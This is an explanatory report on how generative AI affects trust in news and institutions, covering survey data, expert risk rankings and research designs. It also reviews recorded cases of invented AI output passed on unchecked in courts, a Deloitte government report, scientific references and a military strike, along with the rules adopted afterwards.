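### Using AI for news and checking the answers

The share of people who use an AI chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% across the countries in the *Digital News Report 2026*, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among those users, 44% trust the answers. This figure is not comparable with the 40% of people who trusted most news in 2025, because it covers only chatbot users. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them for news, so trust in the answers is probably lower among the whole public.

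Many people say they don't regularly check AI answers against their sources. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. Of the people who had seen AI answers in search results, about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources.

People may overstate how much they check when surveyed, because checking sounds responsible and they forget the times they didn't. Kim and colleagues' experiment recorded clicks, and most participants never opened a source. Even people who open a source may not read it closely enough to notice an error.

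### How experts rank the risks

Researchers have also asked experts which harms from AI worry them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

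The experts considered the harm that 24 risks could cause over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Separately, each expert chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns.

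False information ranked fifth for severity in a scenario where organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Its average score was 3.44 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Over-reliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the greatest concerns.

The exact ranks near the top mean little, because the highest-rated risk scored 3.49, only 0.05 more than false information. The study also split misinformation into errors that AI spreads inadvertently ("false information"), deliberate disinformation, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. About 22% of experts listed each of the last two among their greatest concerns, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

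Over-reliance may have ranked low in severity partly because of the scale. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but had no category for losing a skill or the habit of checking. Its description of catastrophe did explicitly include a global breakdown of truth and trust. The study's definition of over-reliance also covered emotional dependence on AI, as well as accepting wrong output.

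These rankings reflect expert judgement, not measurements of how often harm occurs. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts can correct misunderstandings by seeing each other's reasons, but this does not make up for missing evidence.

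### Why the polls cannot isolate AI's effect

A national poll taken before and after ChatGPT's release has no comparison group, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of AI from the effects of elections, wars, inflation and the aftermath of the pandemic, which affected the same people over the same years. A flat or rising trend could also hide a loss of trust caused by AI. If AI reduced trust in newspapers by three points and a change in politics raised it by four, the poll would show a rise of one point.

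The samples are also too small to reveal modest effects. To reliably detect a two-point change between polls, Gallup would need to survey roughly 8,000 people in each, about eight times as many as it does now. Even polls that large would not show why trust had changed.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't introduces other problems. Users tend to be younger, and some may turn to a chatbot because they already distrust the press, in which case their AI use didn't cause that distrust.

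Comparing changes between age groups avoids some of this. Pew found that between 2025 and 2026, trust in national news rose from 51% to 60% among adults under 30, who use chatbots most, and from 62% to 70% among those 65 and over. These similar rises give no sign that heavier AI use held trust down, but young and old people differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it did.

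### Studies that could find a cause

Researchers could learn more if an AI product reached some places before others. Suppose a search engine adds AI summaries in one region a year before another. Over that year, the share of people who trust the news falls from 45% to 41% in the first region and from 44% to 43% in the second. The extra fall of three percentage points is an estimate of the summaries' effect, if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions.

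In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used this approach to study an earlier technology, mobile internet. They compared 2,232 regions in 116 countries as it spread between 2008 and 2017, and found that it reduced approval of governments on average. The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet. They also found that mobile internet helped expose real corruption, so some of the lost approval may have been deserved. A similar study of AI would also have to consider whether any loss of trust was deserved.

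Such comparisons are harder with chatbots because they became available in most countries at almost the same time. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from its data protection authority, but that is probably too short to change trust in a court or government. Gradual launches of AI features in search engines, schools or public services are more promising to study.

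Another approach is to survey the same people repeatedly, before and after they start using AI. This would show whether their trust was already falling before they started. Something else could change at the same time, such as a new job or a growing interest in politics, so the evidence would be stronger if researchers gave AI access to a randomly chosen group.

People also cannot reliably report how much AI-made content they have seen, because they often fail to recognise it. With respondents' permission, researchers could link survey answers to records of the posts, search summaries and chatbot replies each person saw, then test whether trust fell more among people who saw more false content. However, people who already distrust institutions may be more likely to seek out such content.

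No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used these methods to estimate generative AI's effect on trust in institutions across a whole population. The closest is the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, which tested only how a quiz about AI fakes affected one newspaper's readers.

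## Recorded cases of institutions misled by AI output

Records of individual failures can show how an institution came to rely on false output and who was harmed, whereas polls cannot isolate AI's effect on trust. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents of harm. The way someone used the AI contributed to the harm in 301 of them (60%), and 198 of those were malicious uses such as deepfake scams. Honest reliance on wrong output was less common in the reports. The researchers coded 56 incidents as hallucinations and 23 as improper use, in which someone used AI for professional work without properly reviewing the result.

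Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI. For example, when a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the other side has to spend time looking for it. Such cases usually happen only when the AI invents something and a person passes it on without checking it.

Like all incident counts, these figures leave out uses that caused no harm and over-represent the kinds of error that people tend to catch. If lawyers and hospital staff each made 100 errors with AI, and other people caught 90 of the lawyers' errors but only 10 of the hospital staff's, the records would contain nine times as many legal errors as hospital errors. Li and colleagues add that employees may hide their use of AI, and that the databases miss slow harms such as deskilling because they define an incident as a single event. When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers coded the worst plausible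 outcome.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not cover fake citations that nobody noticed, and many of its entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

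People without a lawyer account for most of the cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He attributes 64% to people representing themselves, but warns that this does not show who makes errors most often.

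The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the fall and told Robert that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds older decisions. Errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which wrote in a February ruling that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

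#### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. One of the passenger's lawyers had limited access to federal precedents and asked ChatGPT for some, and it invented at least six. A colleague signed the brief citing them without checking that they existed. When the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by the citations and filed copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

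In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel penalised them for defending the citations after the court questioned them, as well as for failing to check them.

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check a brief, which gives courts a protection that most institutions lack, but the burden of checking falls on the innocent side. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants reported invented quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without checking and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to object again.

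People can also cite something an AI made up without meaning to use AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

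#### Rulings that contained false citations

Judges have sometimes adopted AI errors in their orders. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order for the trial judge to sign, a common practice in American courts. The judge signed the order, which denied the wife's request to reopen the case and cited two decisions that did not exist. The wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had produced them. In June 2025 it cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

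A month later, two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases reported errors such as invented quotations. Both judges later told a senator that a staff member had used AI to help draft the ruling and that the court had issued it before the usual review. In all three cases, somebody affected by the ruling read it closely enough to object, which a person without a lawyer might not have been able to do.

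### The Deloitte report

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and quoted an invented passage from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department noticed these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, spotted them and told the press.

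Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report in October, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The firm did not publicly say whether the AI had caused the errors. It repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

That reassurance is only partly convincing. If the conclusions never depended on the invented sources, those sources made the report look better supported than it was. The department had hired outside experts partly to get an independent judgement, so it was poorly placed to check their work, and nobody had a duty to check the report as Rudge did.

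### References to papers that do not exist

Scientific papers offer the best measurements of how often AI errors get through, because researchers can look up millions of references automatically. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references from biomedical papers published since January 2023. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that 4,046 were fake, spread across 2,810 papers. One paper had 18 fakes among its 30 references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing a fake reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

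Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they measured the share that failed before ChatGPT and counted only the later increase as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a collection of biology papers posted before peer review, to 1.91% in SSRN, a similar collection for social science and law.

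Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles, are invented. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The Columbia team found only about 57 per 10,000, even in early 2026. Its count is probably too low because it checked only references with an identifying number, which invented references may lack. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if authors now cite more real material that the databases do not cover. Both studies nevertheless found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

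AI is the most likely cause of the rise in invented references, though neither study can trace each one to a model. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use. Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) could also be responsible for some.

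#### Why reviewers miss them

Few authors, moderators, editors or peer reviewers seem to check a paper's references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv, a repository for papers not yet peer reviewed, got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. That figure may be somewhat too high, because some references counted as invented may be real works missing from the databases, and authors had no reason to remove those.

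Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who checked a handful would probably miss them. Unlike an opposing lawyer, a reviewer gains little from finding an invented reference. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers in which the main reason workers didn't check AI output was that nobody paid attention to the errors.

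Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Columbia audit. According to Topaz, other papers already cite some of the fakes, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. The audit did not show that the fakes had worsened any patient's treatment. An invented reference can still mislead readers by making a claim look supported, as apparently relevant passages did for the physicians who used CORA. Zhao and colleagues also found that a growing number of invented titles appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, which makes them harder to recognise as fake.

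### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, though counts vary. The article's headline, from a partisan newsletter, overstates the evidence. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, which named over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts.

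The error seems to have started with an old record. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database.

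US Central Command, which ran the operation, used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system for combining intelligence about possible targets. Officials said some of the command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If so, Maven could have contributed to the strike without producing false output. Staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be over-reliance.

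Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can meet its specification while users expect it to do something else.

The published accounts do not establish what Maven displayed about the school or who approved the target. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the strike would have happened without AI, because the outdated record alone might have led to it.

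### The Horizon precedent

The British Post Office's Horizon affair shows what can happen when managers and courts trust a computer over people, although the software was not AI. In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, whose faults could make money appear to be missing from a branch. Managers believed the software rather than the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and sub-postmasters could hardly provide that evidence without access to Fujitsu's records. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions. It took two decades to correct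 the error, partly because the organisations best able to check the software kept defending it.

### Rules adopted afterwards

Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file, so most court responses spell out that duty or penalise people who ignore it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but rejected it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, also a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. Both courts said that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been open about what happened.

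Penalties do not deter everyone. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer, told that a filing cited an invented case, promised it would not happen again and then cited more invented cases in the next sentence. Output from specialist tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, though those tools have since changed. Checking has become cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project for comparing citations with court records.

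Contracts can give a buyer similar protection. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that departments can use to control how suppliers use AI. A clause requiring only disclosure would not have caught Deloitte's errors. The department would also have needed someone to check the references before it accepted the report, and a right to withhold payment if they were false.

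Scientific publishers have begun to check references and penalise authors. arXiv has announced bans for researchers who submit invented references. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

Automatic checks still need a person to confirm the results. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems.

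| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more in ordinary use because invented references are much rarer there. If 27 of 10,000 references were invented, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 5,060 real ones. Many of the false alarms came from trouble reading PDF files or from gaps in the databases, so publishers that receive references in a structured format should have fewer.

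### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied whether large companies publicly acknowledge risks from AI. They examined 539 documents from 200 companies, including the world's 100 largest by market value. Of those 100, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41%, while 16% acknowledged that AI can spread false information by accident and 6% acknowledged over-reliance or unsafe use. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk.

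A company that says nothing publicly about AI risks may still be acting on them. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they seldom said which risk a measure addressed, so an outsider could not tell whether anyone checks AI output before the company relies on it. Companies have reason to keep quiet, since admitting a risk may invite criticism. The study also covered only publicly traded companies, so it left out Deloitte, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew the sample.

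### Embarrassment or lost trust

None of these cases includes a measurement of public trust before and after it. Li and colleagues coded only four of their 499 incidents as a loss of trust in institutions, and another 58 as a loss of confidence or trust that damaged someone's reputation. These codes record how the researchers interpreted incident reports, not what the public thought.

People close to the cases mostly warn of possible harm. In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented opinions were "potentially harming the reputation of judges and courts", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In the same article, Charlotin says that a lawyer caught with fake citations loses all credibility but may still win the case on its merits. The Gallup polls described earlier show no large fall in Americans' confidence in the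 criminal justice system or the Supreme Court as these cases multiplied, though the polls could not have detected a small one.

Beyond the embarrassment, opposing parties paid for unnecessary work, and a court denied a woman's request based on decisions that did not exist. Whether such cases should lower trust depends on what the institution did. People have some reason to trust a court that catches an invented citation, but a publisher that leaves one in place after an audit gives them a reason for distrust. Researchers could test whether the public agrees by telling some people about a judge who caught a false citation and others about a judge who relied on one.
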